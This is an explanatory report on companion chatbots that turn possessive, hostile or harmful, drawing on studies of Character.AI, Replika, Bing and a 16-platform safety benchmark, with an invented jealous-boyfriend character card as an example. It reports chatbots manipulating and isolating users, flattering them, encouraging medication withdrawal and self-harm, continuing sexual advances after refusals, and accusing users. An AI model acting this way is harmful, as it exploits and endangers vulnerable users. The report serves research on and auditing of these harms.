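Character.AI's form for creating a character requires only a name and a greeting, which is the character's first message in every chat. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes three main optional fields: a tagline that helps people find the character, a description and a definition. *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI* (Lee and Joseph, 2025) gives limits of 500 letters for the description and 32,000 for the definition. The definition is free text, so users can include sample dialogue in it.

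Here is an invented card for a mildly possessive boyfriend.

| Field | Text |
|---|---|
| Name | Evan |
| Tagline | Your boyfriend, who missed you today |
| Greeting | He looks up as you come in. "You're twenty minutes late. Who were you with?" |
| Description | 24, works in a record shop, makes good soup. Loyal. Gets jealous easily. |
| Sample dialogue | When you mention dinner with a friend, Evan says, "Again? You saw her on Tuesday. Text me when you get there, and when you leave." |

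The record shop and the soup give the model almost no information about how Evan treats people, and "loyal" fits a kind boyfriend as well as a possessive one. "Gets jealous easily" names a trait but not how he acts on it, since a jealous man might sulk, joke about it or apologize. The sample dialogue shows both how Evan acts and what sets him off. He keeps count of his girlfriend's evenings out and wants her to report her movements. A model that continues patterns will probably respond the same way when the user mentions any other friend.

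The greeting works differently because it's already part of the chat. It treats the user as someone who owes Evan an explanation, so the user will probably reply with an excuse or a protest, and either one continues the quarrel. The greeting should therefore have the most effect on the first few replies. In a long chat, it may be cut from the model's input, while the platform can keep sending the rest of the card.

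This ranking of the lines follows from the theory of how models play characters, and a tester could check it by deleting one line at a time. Kieserman and colleagues list how a card's text affects a chatbot's behavior among the questions that still need research.

Many real cards contain less than Evan's. Lee and Joseph found descriptions on 33% of characters and definitions on only 4%. The second figure may be too low, because most characters' full definitions are hidden from visitors and a program that copies public pages would miss them. But when a card contains only a name and a greeting, the model must generate nearly all of the character itself. Given only the greeting above, it could have Evan demand his girlfriend's phone or give her a birthday cake.

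### What users create

Lee and Joseph copied public pages from Character.AI between July 2024 and January 2025 and analyzed 2.1 million English greetings. At least a quarter of the characters came from existing fiction or were based on celebrities. Anime and video games were the most popular sources.

They then used a program to group greetings by theme. Relationship drama with a male character was among the most popular themes. Its boyfriends and husbands range from supportive to jealous to abusive, and in some greetings the user has to win the love of a man who treats them badly. The most popular romantic theme, shy crushes at school, was much gentler. Other greetings include partners who comfort an autistic user during a meltdown, or scenes in which a transgender user comes out.

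The user often plays the weaker character. Two annotators who didn't know the purpose of the study each read 300 greetings. In 42.8% of their answers they judged the user less powerful than the other characters, and in 16.8% more powerful. They judged the user more feminine in 33.3% and less feminine in 9.7%. A weak role isn't itself abuse, since the user may be a new student or a tourist who meets a prince, but a controlling character can exploit it.

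Four of the ten most-used characters greet the user with an insult or a threat. One of them, Alice the Bully, had 259 million chats and begins by calling the user a dweeb, though users can expect bullying from a character with that name. None of the four is introduced as a romantic partner.

Kieserman and colleagues collected 5.8 million characters between April and August 2025 and coded 2,468 of them by hand, 1,468 from among the most popular and 1,000 picked at random.

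| What the card sets up | Popular characters | Random characters |
|---|---|---|
| Intimate relationship with the user | 63% | 51% |
| Unequal power | 26% | 16% |
| Violence or abuse | 22% | 12% |
| Unhealthy attachment, such as obsession or jealousy | 18% | 9% |
| Organized crime | 8% | 3% |

The figure for violence overstates how many characters are abusive partners, because it includes gangsters who are murderous toward others but gentle with the user. However, characters were violent toward users more often than users were violent toward characters. One card with 23 million interactions describes a partner who yells at the user and slaps them, and then asks whether the two love each other. The figure for unhealthy attachment is more relevant here, and it means that nearly one in five of the most popular cards describes a character something like Evan.

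Graphika's *Character Flaws* (2025) counted three more extreme kinds of character on five platforms at the end of January 2025: sexualized minors, characters that encourage eating disorders or self-harm, and hateful or violent extremists. None of these categories covers a jealous or threatening lover. The report found more than 10,000 sexualized minor characters, nearly all of them on Chub AI. No platform had more than 50 extremist characters, and the report's key findings give no count for characters that encourage eating disorders or self-harm. The searches relied on key terms, so they would have missed characters without telltale labels.

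### A safety test of sixteen platforms

The surveys describe only the character cards. The largest test of the characters' replies is in *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms*, by Wei, Zhang and Tyson, presented at the NDSS computer security conference in February 2026.

The researchers chose 16 busy platforms, including Character.AI, JanitorAI, PolyBuzz and Talkie, and left out Replika because it offers each user a single private companion. On each platform they tested 100 of the most popular characters and 100 others picked at random from the default listing. The 5,000 questions came from SALAD-Bench, a standard test set that covers 16 kinds of harm, such as fraud, dangerous information and toxic content. They asked each character 50 questions, enough to cover the full set twice on each platform.

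Every question began a new chat. The researchers asked it twice in a row, because some characters give a fixed first reply whatever the user types, and they joined the two answers together. A language model called MD-Judge then rated the result from 1 to 5, with 3 or more counting as unsafe. It agreed with human judges on 85% of a sample of 500 answers. A character's or platform's score is the share of its answers that were unsafe:

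$$U=\frac{\text{unsafe answers}}{\text{questions asked}}$$

(Adult content didn't count against characters that the platform allows to produce it.)

The platforms' rates averaged 65.1%, ranging from just under 39% for LoveScape to about 80% for Joyland. Ten ordinary models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, averaged 17.7%, and none reached 25%.

Most of this evidence concerns dangerous advice rather than abuse. PolyBuzz and Talkie tried to keep departing users from leaving most often in the farewell audit by De Freitas and colleagues, yet they were among the five safest platforms here. A companion can apparently be fairly careful about fraud and still try to stop users from ending a chat.

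The judge sometimes classed an unsafe answer as toxic although the question belonged to another category, and the rate of such answers comes closer to measuring how the characters treat people. They made up 7.7% of the platforms' unsafe answers and 3.2% of the ordinary models'. Multiplying by the overall rates of unsafe answers gives roughly 5% of all answers on the platforms and 0.6% from the ordinary models. These answers aren't necessarily insults aimed at the user, but they suggest that the characters sometimes turned nasty without an obvious cue.

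### Which characters gave unsafe replies

The researchers had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, label each character's traits from its public profile. To compare characters across platforms, they subtracted the platform's score from the character's:

$$U_{\text{norm}}(c)=U(c)-U(\text{platform of }c)$$

| Trait | Average difference, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Villain, criminal, sex worker or adult content creator | more than +15 |
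| Cruel, vain or corrupt | about +13 |
| Enemy of the user | +8 |
| Dislikes the user | +5 |
| Likes the user | −2 |
| Friend of the user | −4 |
| Child | −10 |
| Humble, optimistic or diplomatic | about −10 |

Race made no significant difference to the overall score, and male and female characters scored about the same. A single character's score is far less certain than these group averages. If the true rate is 65%, a score based on only 50 questions has a margin of error of about 13 points.

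Evan wouldn't stand out on some of these measures. He likes the user, a trait associated with slightly safer answers, and he might well refuse to explain how to forge a check. Testers would need to ask him about friends, bedtimes and passwords to detect his abusive behavior.

### The card or the platform's model

The gap between 65.1% and 17.7% could come from the cards, the platforms' own models and settings, or both, because the ordinary models were tested without either.

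| | No character | User-written character |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 17.7% | Not tested |
| Platform's model | Not tested | 65.1% |

If the ordinary models had played the same characters and given unsafe answers 60% of the time, the cards, or role-play in general, would be enough to produce most of the gap. If the figure had been 20%, the cards alone would have very little effect, and the more likely causes would be the platform's fine-tuning and hidden prompts, or a combination of those with the cards.

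The trait differences are better evidence about cards, because subtracting the platform's score rules out the explanation that cruel characters are just more common on unsafe platforms. But characters on the same platform may run under different settings. Nine platforms allow only some characters to produce adult content. On all nine, those characters had higher unsafe rates, and the difference was statistically significant on five. Wei and colleagues suggest that training or prompts for adult content may weaken other kinds of safety. If cruel characters more often have the adult setting, part of the apparent effect of cruelty could come from the platform's settings. A difference linked to one trait may also come from another, since a user who makes a character tall and strong may make him violent too.

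Humble and diplomatic characters had rates of unsafe answers about 10 points below their platform's average. On a platform with the average rate, such characters would still answer about 55% of questions unsafely, three times the rate for ordinary models. Nasty personalities therefore can't explain most of the gap between characters and ordinary models, which suggests a cause that the characters share. That cause could be the model, the platform's prompt, or simply playing a character.

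*Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, a smaller test, also found harmful replies from seemingly benign characters. It skipped Character.AI characters with names like "Toxic Girlfriend" and chose two that it considered neutral, "Boyfriend" and "Arranged Girlfriend". When simulated users talked to them, 35.7% of the replies counted as harmful, though caring was still the most common emotion in the replies after neutral. The result is hard to attribute to the model alone, because the simulated users steered the chats and the characters may have had definitions that visitors couldn't see.

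Outsiders could fill in both missing cells of the table fairly easily. They could paste public cards into an ordinary model and create a nearly blank character on each platform, with a plain name and "Hello" as its greeting. To study abuse in particular, they could put Evan on all 16 platforms, along with a secure version of him who says "Have fun, tell me about it later." The difference in behavior between the two characters on one platform would measure the card's effect there. If Evan behaved differently from one platform to the next, the platforms' models or settings would be responsible.

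### How one card reaches millions of people

New characters on Character.AI are public by default. People find them through search, the front page and links, and each profile shows how many interactions the character has had. Lee and Joseph found that the median character had 373 interactions, while 1.6% of characters accounted for over 80% of the total.

Ranking cards by use would favour some cards over others, as Chai's reward model favours some replies, but the effect could be much larger. Choosing among four replies can make a type of reply at most four times as common. If 1.6% of cards get 80% of the use, a type of card that filled that 1.6% would be 50 times as common in people's chats as in the catalogue.

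The real effect looks much smaller. Unhealthy attachment was twice as common among popular character cards as among random ones (18% versus 9%), and violence was nearly twice as common. Neither survey examined how Character.AI ranks characters, so the doubling may come from the ranking, from users who search for such characters, or from popular authors who like to write them. In the safety test, popular characters also gave more unsafe answers than random ones on 13 of the 16 platforms. The difference was statistically significant on eight platforms and was at most 10 points.

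Few people who chat with a popular character know who wrote it or how. They see a name, a picture, a tagline and a greeting. Users can see Evan's jealousy in his greeting, but another author could write "Hey, I missed you!" as the greeting and put the jealousy in a hidden definition. A user would then discover it only when they mentioned a friend.

Platforms could warn users about unsafe characters sooner. Wei and colleagues trained a program to identify the least safe characters from their traits, popularity and adult setting. It reached an F1 score of 0.81, where 1 would mean that it caught every such character with no false alarms. That score is somewhat inflated because they left out borderline characters. For toxic content alone, the best score was 0.70. The program would still be accurate enough to support a warning label on a character's profile.

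### Who is responsible for what a character says

Users disagree about who is to blame for bad experiences with characters. Kieserman and colleagues read 2,078 Reddit posts, mostly from communities devoted to Character.AI, and found people blaming the platform, the character's author and the person chatting. One user blamed authors who didn't understand the site. Another asked someone who had complained of an aggressive character what they had done to make it act like that.

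Authors who wanted dark fiction and labeled it honestly have a good defense. Lee and Joseph point out that the stories about difficult men closely resemble existing romance novels, and Wei and colleagues say that a world of only inoffensive characters would lack depth. Authors also have limited control over their characters. Some work hard to learn how the form affects a character, but it still departs from the story. Some put a disclaimer in the greeting and others take a misbehaving character offline to rewrite it, but authors can do little else.

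The person chatting chose the character and writes half of the conversation. Someone who picks "Handsome and Toxic Boyfriend" and provokes him has little reason to blame the author. But that choice covers only what the user could see, and some characters do things that neither their card nor the user seems to ask for. Reddit users complained of characters that turned family scenes into flirtation, and one proposed marriage after a single compliment. (Complaints about too little sexual content were far more common.)

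The platform usually bears the largest share of responsibility, because it controls more of the causes than anyone else. Character.AI does more than publish the characters users write, since its own model writes the replies. The company also decides which characters to feature and what to filter, and it can read chats that the characters' creators never see. Companies behind AI companions also profit when users invest in the relationship, as Chen and Hiniker (2026) note in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*. They interviewed 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with companions on various platforms, and some described unwanted sexual advances and companions that begged for love.

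So an author who wrote Evan for a few friends shouldn't get most of the blame if a platform shows him to ten million people without a warning. Authors can still be blamed for disguising an abusive character as a kind one.

### What the platforms allow

Platforms have clearer rules about sex than about possessiveness. When Wei and colleagues ran their tests, Character.AI and Talkie didn't allow any character to produce sexually explicit content. Five platforms, including PolyBuzz and Joyland, allowed it for all characters, and the other nine labeled characters individually. Enforcement was poor, and characters that weren't supposed to produce adult content gave unsafe answers to an average of 46% of the questions about it.

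Character.AI bans sexual material involving children and checks new cards for slurs and profanity, but Kieserman and colleagues found a character whose card described it as a pedophile. It was still there several months after they reported it. In November 2025 the company barred under-18s from open-ended chat; before that, the minimum age in the United States was 13.

The surveys mention no rule against possessive or violent partners on Character.AI. In practice the site tolerated them in 2025, since they were common among its most popular characters and some had "toxic" in their names. Kieserman and colleagues suggest letting users hide characters meant for intimacy, or adding content tags like those on Archive of Our Own, but they warn that tags won't be enough. Fan fiction writers know what happens in a story before they tag it, but nobody can review a chat before the model writes it,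 so platforms will probably have to audit the characters' replies.

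## How abuse escalates within a long conversation

A companion chatbot can be kind in its first message and accusatory by its fortieth, even though nobody has changed the model, the persona prompt or the character card. The rest of the context has changed, because it now includes the conversation so far. Three feedback loops could turn one jealous line into many: the model's earlier lines become part of its input, the user chooses among regenerated replies, and the product's memory carries the result into the next chat.

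### Three feedback loops

Suppose a user mentions lunch with a friend and the companion happens to answer, "You never told me about her." The user explains who the friend is. Both lines are now in the context for the model's next reply, and together they resemble a scene in which a jealous man has questioned his partner and she has begun to defend herself. Scenes like that usually continue as quarrels. By the inference described earlier, the companion's line is also evidence that the speaker is a jealous man.

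The user's replies probably cause much of the escalation. A perfect predictor would not, on average, become more jealous from its own lines alone, so a user who keeps making excuses may well be what drives it. If she laughs off the jealousy and asks about the character's day, the model has a different scene to continue.

Long chats can also weaken the persona a developer wrote. According to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), Li and colleagues found in 2024 that a Llama 2 model had drifted significantly from its assigned personality within eight rounds of talking to itself. This needn't make a companion worse, since a jealous lover persona could fade in the same way as a kind one.

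The reroll button also lets the user select which replies stay in the conversation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of replies are possessive at first, and that each possessive reply the user keeps doubles the rate for the next turn. A user who enjoys jealousy looks at up to four replies per turn and keeps a possessive one if it appears. The chance of finding one is calculated the same way as for Chai's four candidate replies.

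| Turn | Chance that one reply is possessive | Chance of finding one in four tries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 18.5% |
| 2 | 10% | 34% |
| 3 | 20% | 59% |

A user who always accepts the first reply has a 0.1% chance (0.05 × 0.10 × 0.20) of getting three possessive replies in a row. With the same model, the chance is about 3.8% (0.185 × 0.344 × 0.590) for a user who regenerates replies to look for possessive ones, which is 38 times as high. A user who keeps regenerating at each turn until the reply is possessive needs 35 replies on average (20 for the first turn, 10 for the second and 5 for the third).

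A user who dislikes possessive replies can make them rarer by rerolling them. If he rerolls up to three times per turn, he is left with a possessive reply only when all four tries are possessive, which happens in one turn out of 625 even at the 20% rate. The kind reply he keeps becomes part of the context, so the rate should then fall instead of doubling. This loop works without any training, though some companies also train on rerolls.

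A saved chat usually shows only the replies the user kept, so someone reading it later can't tell whether the chatbot produced a jealous line on the first try or the twentieth.

Memory can carry a quarrel into a new chat, so starting one doesn't end this loop as it does the other two. The product might store a note such as "User upset Evan by having lunch with Anna, then apologized." The next evening, it adds the note to the context of a new chat. If the user mentions that she is busy on Friday, the chatbot is now likely to reply with a remark about Anna, and if she apologizes again, the product may store a second note. A summary could make this worse if it records the quarrel but omits the forty pleasant messages around it, or it could help if it leaves out the angry wording.

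There seems to be no public test of the memory loop in a companion app, although some users have built something like it by hand. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who repeatedly engaged in sexual role-play with a chatbot and asked it for a message that would preserve its personality despite the safeguards. The user pasted the message into a series of new chats, revising it along the way. Other people in the study used rituals and coded messages to check that a new session still contained "their" chatbot.

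### Bing in February 2023

Microsoft ran into problems with long chats within days of launching its Bing chatbot. Users posted conversations in which it insulted them, sulked or declared its love. People usually call the episode "Sydney", after an internal code name the chatbot sometimes used for itself. Newman's *Microsoft Responds to Feedback About Creepy AI* quotes a reply in which the chatbot accused a user of trying to deceive, confuse and annoy it, and added, "I have been a good Bing."

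About a week after the launch, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* acknowledged that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or users could provoke it into replies that didn't fit its intended tone. Microsoft explained that very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering. The model also sometimes reflected the tone of the user's messages, though Microsoft said this took a lot of prompting, so most people wouldn't see it. Some sessions had lasted two hours, and Microsoft admitted that it hadn't fully envisioned people using the chat for "social entertainment".

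Microsoft then limited users to 5 chat turns per session and 50 per day, according to OnMSFT's *Major quality improvement coming to the new Bing this week* (2023). By April, Microsoft was calling the problem "conversational drift". *The new Bing* (2023), the company's account of its safety measures, uses that term and confirms the limit on turns. It also explains that the model received the recent conversation along with each new message, which the first feedback loop requires.

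If length confuses the model, a long chat should go wrong even when the user is polite, whereas if the model mirrors the user's tone, a short, rude chat should be enough. Microsoft could have compared these two explanations, but its five-turn limit addressed both causes at once, so it doesn't show which was responsible. The company was also changing the product daily and published no rates of hostile replies from before and after the limit.

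Mirroring is a good explanation for a fight that the user started, but it doesn't explain well why Bing insisted to Kevin Roose that he was unhappily married, because Bing introduced that claim itself.

### What moves a model out of its default character

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) measured drift inside three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. It used the direction mentioned earlier, also called the Assistant Axis, which tracks how Assistant-like a model is. The researchers found this direction much as one finds a persona vector, by comparing each model's activity as itself with its activity in up to 275 other roles, from consultants to ghosts.

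They then had three other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The models being tested stayed close to the Assistant when users wanted help with code or writing. They drifted away when users worked through emotional problems, as in therapy, or pressed them about whether AI systems are conscious. All three tested models showed this pattern, whichever model played the user.

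Lu and colleagues also found that vulnerable confessions, demands that the model describe its inner experience and requests for a particular literary voice made the model drift away from the Assistant, while practical questions kept it close. The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous reply. They conclude that a model's position depends mostly on what the user has just written, not on its previous position.

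This counts against a simple version of the first loop, in which a model moves steadily deeper into a role on its own. It fits better with a loop in which the model responds to the user's latest message, which in turn responds to the chat so far. In one example, the researchers told Qwen to play a broker who arranges insider trading, and it started far from the Assistant. A series of ordinary how-to questions brought it back, and it then refused half the time when asked to help with a fake passport. This is only one conversation, but it suggests that a user can sometimes steer a model out of a bad character by asking ordinary questions.

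A model's distance from the Assistant only partly predicts how harmful its answers will be. Across many roles, the correlation between the two was moderate (0.39 to 0.52). An angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but a model that has played the demon gives more harmful answers to later questions. Lu and colleagues interpret this to mean that moving away from the Assistant makes harmful traits possible, while the role determines whether they appear.

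They also limited the movement, with a method they call activation capping. If $h$ is the model's activity at one layer, $v$ the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, and $\tau$ the lowest position allowed, the method replaces $h$ with

$$h - v\cdot\min(\langle h,v\rangle-\tau,\,0)$$

Here $\langle h,v\rangle$ is the current position along the axis. The formula raises any position below $\tau$ to exactly $\tau$ and leaves higher positions unchanged, because the second term is then zero. The researchers capped several layers at once in Qwen and Llama, and harmful replies fell by nearly 60% with no loss on tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction-following and emotional intelligence.

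That figure comes from 1,100 prompts that told the model to play someone willing to help with harmful requests, so it doesn't measure drift in long chats. For long chats, Lu and colleagues offer a few case studies in which they replayed the user's messages from earlier conversations with capping on. In one of the original conversations, a simulated user withdrew from other people, and Qwen's replies included "I will be with you forever." With capping, the replies were still supportive but encouraged contact with others. Because the user's messages were the same both times, the change must come from the capping or from chance. However, the replay doesn't show how the user would have reacted to the better replies.

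The method would be awkward for a companion app, because capping the model at the Assistant's usual position could remove the character along with the drift. A lover character is probably far from the Assistant from the first message. In Gemma, "romantic" was one of the five roles at the far end of a closely related scale. A company might instead set the limit at its own character's normal position, which could preserve a kind girlfriend character, but Lu and colleagues didn't test this. Their simulated users also chatted with models that had no persona prompt and were smaller than the leading ones.

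### Agreeing with the user and turning on the user

Qwen's promise to stay forever is worrying, but it went along with what the user already wanted. Bing, by contrast, attacked someone by accusing them of lying to it. Both behaviors can get worse as a chat goes on, and people often describe both as a chatbot going off the rails, but they probably have different causes.

Having the user change course can show whether a companion is simply agreeing with the user or playing a possessive character. Suppose it has spent an hour telling a lonely man that he needs nobody else, and he then writes that he is going to call his sister. A model that simply agrees with him will approve of the call, while a possessive character will object. Another test is to keep the user calm and friendly throughout. If the companion still grows hostile, mirroring can't explain it.

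Most of the measured harm consists of chatbots agreeing with users. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* used simulated users with depression, anxiety, trauma, eating disorders or the misogynistic beliefs of the incel community. The researchers set up Replika accounts in boyfriend or girlfriend mode and began each with 40 ordinary exchanges, because companion apps often behave differently once they have a history with a user. They then steered the chats into 25 risky scenarios of up to 15 turns.

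Replika's replies were harmful 15.2% of the time, less than half the rate on Character.AI. But 90.9% of its replies supported or echoed the user, while only 1.4% refused or set a boundary. Anger and annoyance each appeared in fewer than 1% of replies. When a simulated user announced a plan to do something dangerous, 72% of the supportive replies were harmful. In one case, a user with an eating disorder planned to go a whole day without food, and Replika offered to help her stick to the plan.

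Replika also wrote lines that would suit a controlling partner. It told a withdrawn user, "You don't need anyone else. I'm here for you." In a scenario about infidelity, it suggested that choosing it over a human partner might lead to something better. The first reply could be agreement or possessiveness, and only what the user did next would show which. The second goes further because it turns the user against a partner.

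The main results pool all the turns of a scenario, so they don't show whether the fifteenth reply was worse than the first. Another limitation is that a language model did the labeling, although it matched human judgments of harm in 87% of the 250 cases the researchers checked.

A smaller test by two American consumer groups did follow individual chats from beginning to end. Hengesbach and Winters (2026), in *No license required*, report on long conversations with five popular Character.AI characters, four therapists and a psychiatrist. One researcher played an unhappy patient on antidepressants and exchanged roughly 100 to 200 messages with each. Two of the five characters ended up supporting the patient in coming off the medication and offering a plan for it. This is how one of them, Therapist 1, changed:

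| Message | What the tester raised | Response from Therapist 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | Maybe stopping the medication | Asked about side effects and whether the doctor knew |
| 63 | Wanting to stop | Praised the user's honesty and bravery |
| 68 | Whether stopping was a good idea | Advised going slowly, under a doctor's guidance |
| 97 | How to reduce the dose | Gave a schedule |
| 108 | Whether this was the right decision | Yes |
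| 115 | The psychiatrist's view that the drug was helping | Suggested forgetting professional advice for a moment |

The decline wasn't steady. The character praised the user at message 63 but became cautious again at message 68. Nearly the same question got opposite answers at messages 68 and 108. In between, the character had supplied the schedule itself, so by message 108 it was judging a plan it had already supported. That is how the first loop would work, with the model's earlier lines making similar ones more likely.

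The tester's wording could also explain the change. By then the tester had gone from "Maybe I should stop" to a firm decision, and a model that goes along with the user would answer those two messages differently in a chat of any length. To isolate the effect of length, a tester could ask the same question after 5, 50 and 150 messages of unrelated talk and regenerate each answer twenty times. Hengesbach and Winters had one chat per character and describe their test as an illustration, not a full review.

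Statements from AI companies make it more plausible that a conversation's length has an effect. Hengesbach and Winters quote OpenAI's admission in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long interactions. They also quote an Anthropic researcher's explanation that earlier messages in a long chat start to outweigh the model's representation of its helpful character. Neither statement was about Character.AI. The tester also received emails announcing new messages from the characters, with links back to the same chats, so a user who follows one continues with the earlier history in place.

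The five characters used praise to side with the patient against the psychiatrist, which might isolate a real patient from medical help. None of them became hostile toward the tester.

### Logs from people who came to harm

Moore and colleagues collected the largest set of real chats from people who came to harm, with 391,562 messages from 19 users. Some users answered a survey that ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Others came through the Human Line Project, a support group for people emotionally harmed by chatbots, and journalists referred a few. The researchers left out logs without signs of delusion. All 19 users had therefore had a bad experience, and one had died by suicide.

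The team read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes, such as a chatbot claiming to be sentient or a user expressing romantic interest. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, checked every message against the codes, with the three preceding messages for context. It agreed with the majority of human raters on 78% of a sample of 560 judgments. Two researchers checked every message it had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts and rejected 51 of the 133 flags for violence.

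The chatbots flattered or affirmed users in more than 70% of their messages. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. After either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages.

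Moore and colleagues say they found correlations, so the last result doesn't show that romance keeps people chatting. People who have fallen for a chatbot probably write more anyway, and a long conversation gives both sides more chances to declare love. The pattern of replies does fit the first loop, since one declaration tends to follow another, but testing that explanation would require changing the chatbot's replies.

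The chatbots encouraged or assisted self-harm after about 10% of the 69 messages in which users expressed suicidal thoughts. When users expressed violent thoughts about others, the chatbots encouraged those thoughts in either 17% or 33% of cases (the paper gives both figures). One man wanted revenge on an AI company that he believed had killed his AI girlfriend. The model suggested that he first try to bring her back and then, if he still wanted revenge, take it with her beside him.

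These logs provide little evidence about abusive companions. When the researchers could identify the model, it was usually GPT-4o, which OpenAI offered as a general assistant. None of the 28 codes covers threats, insults or guilt trips aimed at the user, so the results wouldn't show this behavior if it occurred. The study also can't show how common such spirals are, because it has no comparison group of people who chatted as much and came to no harm.

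*Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) covers more people but relies on reports instead of logs. Of 185 first-hand and second-hand accounts, 55% described delusions and only 8% described a romantic attachment to the AI. Romance may be a smaller part of the problem than it appears from the 19 logs, although people may have left it out of their accounts.

*From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 114 Replika and Character.AI conversations donated by 110 adults who weren't selected for having been harmed. It found signs of emotional overreliance, such as repeatedly seeking comfort from the companion, in 63.2% of the conversations and evidence of harm in 10.5%, or about 12 conversations. Overreliance didn't necessarily lead to harm, and it appeared in only about one in ten of the users' messages.

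The overreliance codes describe what users did, so they don't count the chatbot's jealous or threatening replies. Users also chose which chats to donate and may have kept ugly or embarrassing ones private. Nguyen and colleagues removed 41 transcripts that consisted only of role-play, because a user's lines in a story may not reflect real feelings. That was sensible for studying reliance, but it excluded the chats most likely to include a possessive boyfriend character.

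## User reports, product changes and court records

Replika users have posted screenshots of their chats on Reddit since 2017, and many have complained about the app in store reviews. Lawsuits against Character.AI have since made other chats public, along with claims about how the company built its product. Unlike most of the experiments, this evidence comes from people who were using a companion for their own reasons. But almost none of it isolates the effect of one layer, such as the persona prompt, from the effects of the others.

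### What Reddit users shared

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, collected posts from the six years ending in March 2023 on r/replika, the largest Reddit community for Replika users. They extracted the text from screenshots in the posts, which gave them 35,390 conversation excerpts from 10,149 users. Each excerpt is typically a few exchanges long and comes with the user's comment. Two researchers read 2,000 excerpts to draw up a list of harmful behaviors, and GPT-4o labeled the rest.

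GPT-4o labeled 29.3% of the excerpts as harmful. The two researchers had found harm in 22.7% of their random sample, so GPT-4o probably applied the label more readily than they did.

| Category | What it includes | Share of harmful excerpts |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment and violence | Unwanted sexual advances, simulated assaults, crimes | 34.3% |
| Relational transgression | Disregard, control, manipulation, infidelity | 25.9% |
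| Misinformation | False claims about the world or about itself | 18.7% |
| Verbal abuse and hate | Insults, prejudice | 9.4% |
| Substance abuse and self-harm | Encouraging or making light of either | 7.4% |
| Privacy violations | Hints that it is watching the user | 4.1% |

Only some of the harmful excerpts show abuse of the user. The subcategories closest to it are sexual misconduct (16.3%), verbal abuse (6.4%), control (6.2%) and manipulation (3.5%). Together they make up about a third of the harmful excerpts, or 9% of the whole collection. In one example of control, a user asked whether to leave work early, and Replika said yes, giving as its reason that the user wanted to spend more time with it. In other excerpts, it expressed jealousy when users talked about their human relationships.

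These percentages don't tell us how often Replika behaves this way, because people post the chats that surprise, amuse or upset them. If $h$ is the true share of harmful exchanges, and users are $k$ times as likely to post a harmful one as a harmless one, the share among posts is

$$\frac{kh}{kh+(1-h)}$$

The observed 29% could come from a true rate of 10% if users were about four times as likely to post harmful exchanges as harmless ones, or from a true rate of 1% if they were about 41 times as likely.

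The ranking of the categories is doubtful too, because someone might post a chat in which Replika wants to rob a bank but keep a humiliating sexual one private. Users also provoked some of the violence through a popular community challenge, in which they handed Replika a virtual gun or knife to see what it would do.

### Who started it

Zhang and colleagues also sorted the AI's part in these exchanges into four roles.

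| | AI takes part directly | AI encourages or allows it |
|---|---|---|
| **AI starts the harmful behavior** | Perpetrator: insults the user | Instigator: brings up drugs or self-harm approvingly |
| **User starts it** | Facilitator: joins in or offers help | Enabler: approves, or fails to object |

The top row matters most for understanding the cause. When Replika is a perpetrator or an instigator, the user didn't ask for the behavior, at least in the lines we can see. The researchers argue that developers bear the most responsibility in these cases. But they don't report how many excerpts fall under each role, so we can't say how often Replika began the abuse.

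A screenshot also leaves out what came before it, and the user may have spent the previous hour asking for a cruel character. In one excerpt, a user writes that they fall to the ground, and Replika shoots them in the head. The user began the scene but didn't ask for violence in that message, so Replika counts as the perpetrator. But the excerpt doesn't show whether the shooting came from the training text, a persona prompt or an earlier turn of the same role-play.

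### Clues in the store reviews

In *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025) of Drexel University searched Replika's Google Play Store reviews for complaints of sexual harassment. They started with 154,315 reviews from September 2017 to October 2023 and narrowed them to 35,105 negative ones of moderate length. GPT-3.5 flagged 1,040 of these as complaints. The researchers checked each flagged review and kept 800, or 2.3% of the negative reviews. They didn't check the tens of thousands that GPT-3.5 didn't flag, so the true number is probably somewhat higher.

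Persistent disregard for users' boundaries appeared in 177 of the 800 complaints (22%), or about 0.5% of the negative reviews. Drexel University's own summary, *What Happens When a Companion Chatbot Crosses the Line?*, misleadingly reports this as 22% of users.

The reviews are more useful as clues to cause. In 79 of them, the advances came unusually early. One user reported that at the seventh message the companion offered blurred lingerie pictures because it had "missed" the user. A chat that short has almost no context and no memory, so slow escalation can't explain the advance. The user's own settings can't always be to blame either, because people who had chosen a friend or a brother as their companion also reported advances.

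The 177 reviews about persistence describe a chatbot that carried on after "no", "stop" and repeated downvotes. One user mentioned being in a relationship, and Replika replied that it would tie them up and have its way with them. We'd expect this from a model that had learned from romances in which the suitor treats a refusal as an obstacle. But a weak model that lost track of the conversation could behave the same way, and some reviewers complained about that kind of forgetfulness.

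Another 93 reviews describe Replika starting a sexual conversation or sending a blurred picture, after which the app offered a paid subscription. A language model can flirt without anyone having planned it, but someone at the company had to put the blurred pictures behind a paywall. It's less clear whether the company also made Replika flirt to trigger the offer, or only charged for flirting that the model already produced.

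### Did Replika learn it from its users?

Namvarpour and colleagues cite a Reddit post by Eugenia Kuyda, chief executive of Replika's developer, Luka, who said that by August 2021 Replika was using its own version of GPT-2, fine-tuned on user feedback. As they report it, she described how the model was trained but did not explain the advances.

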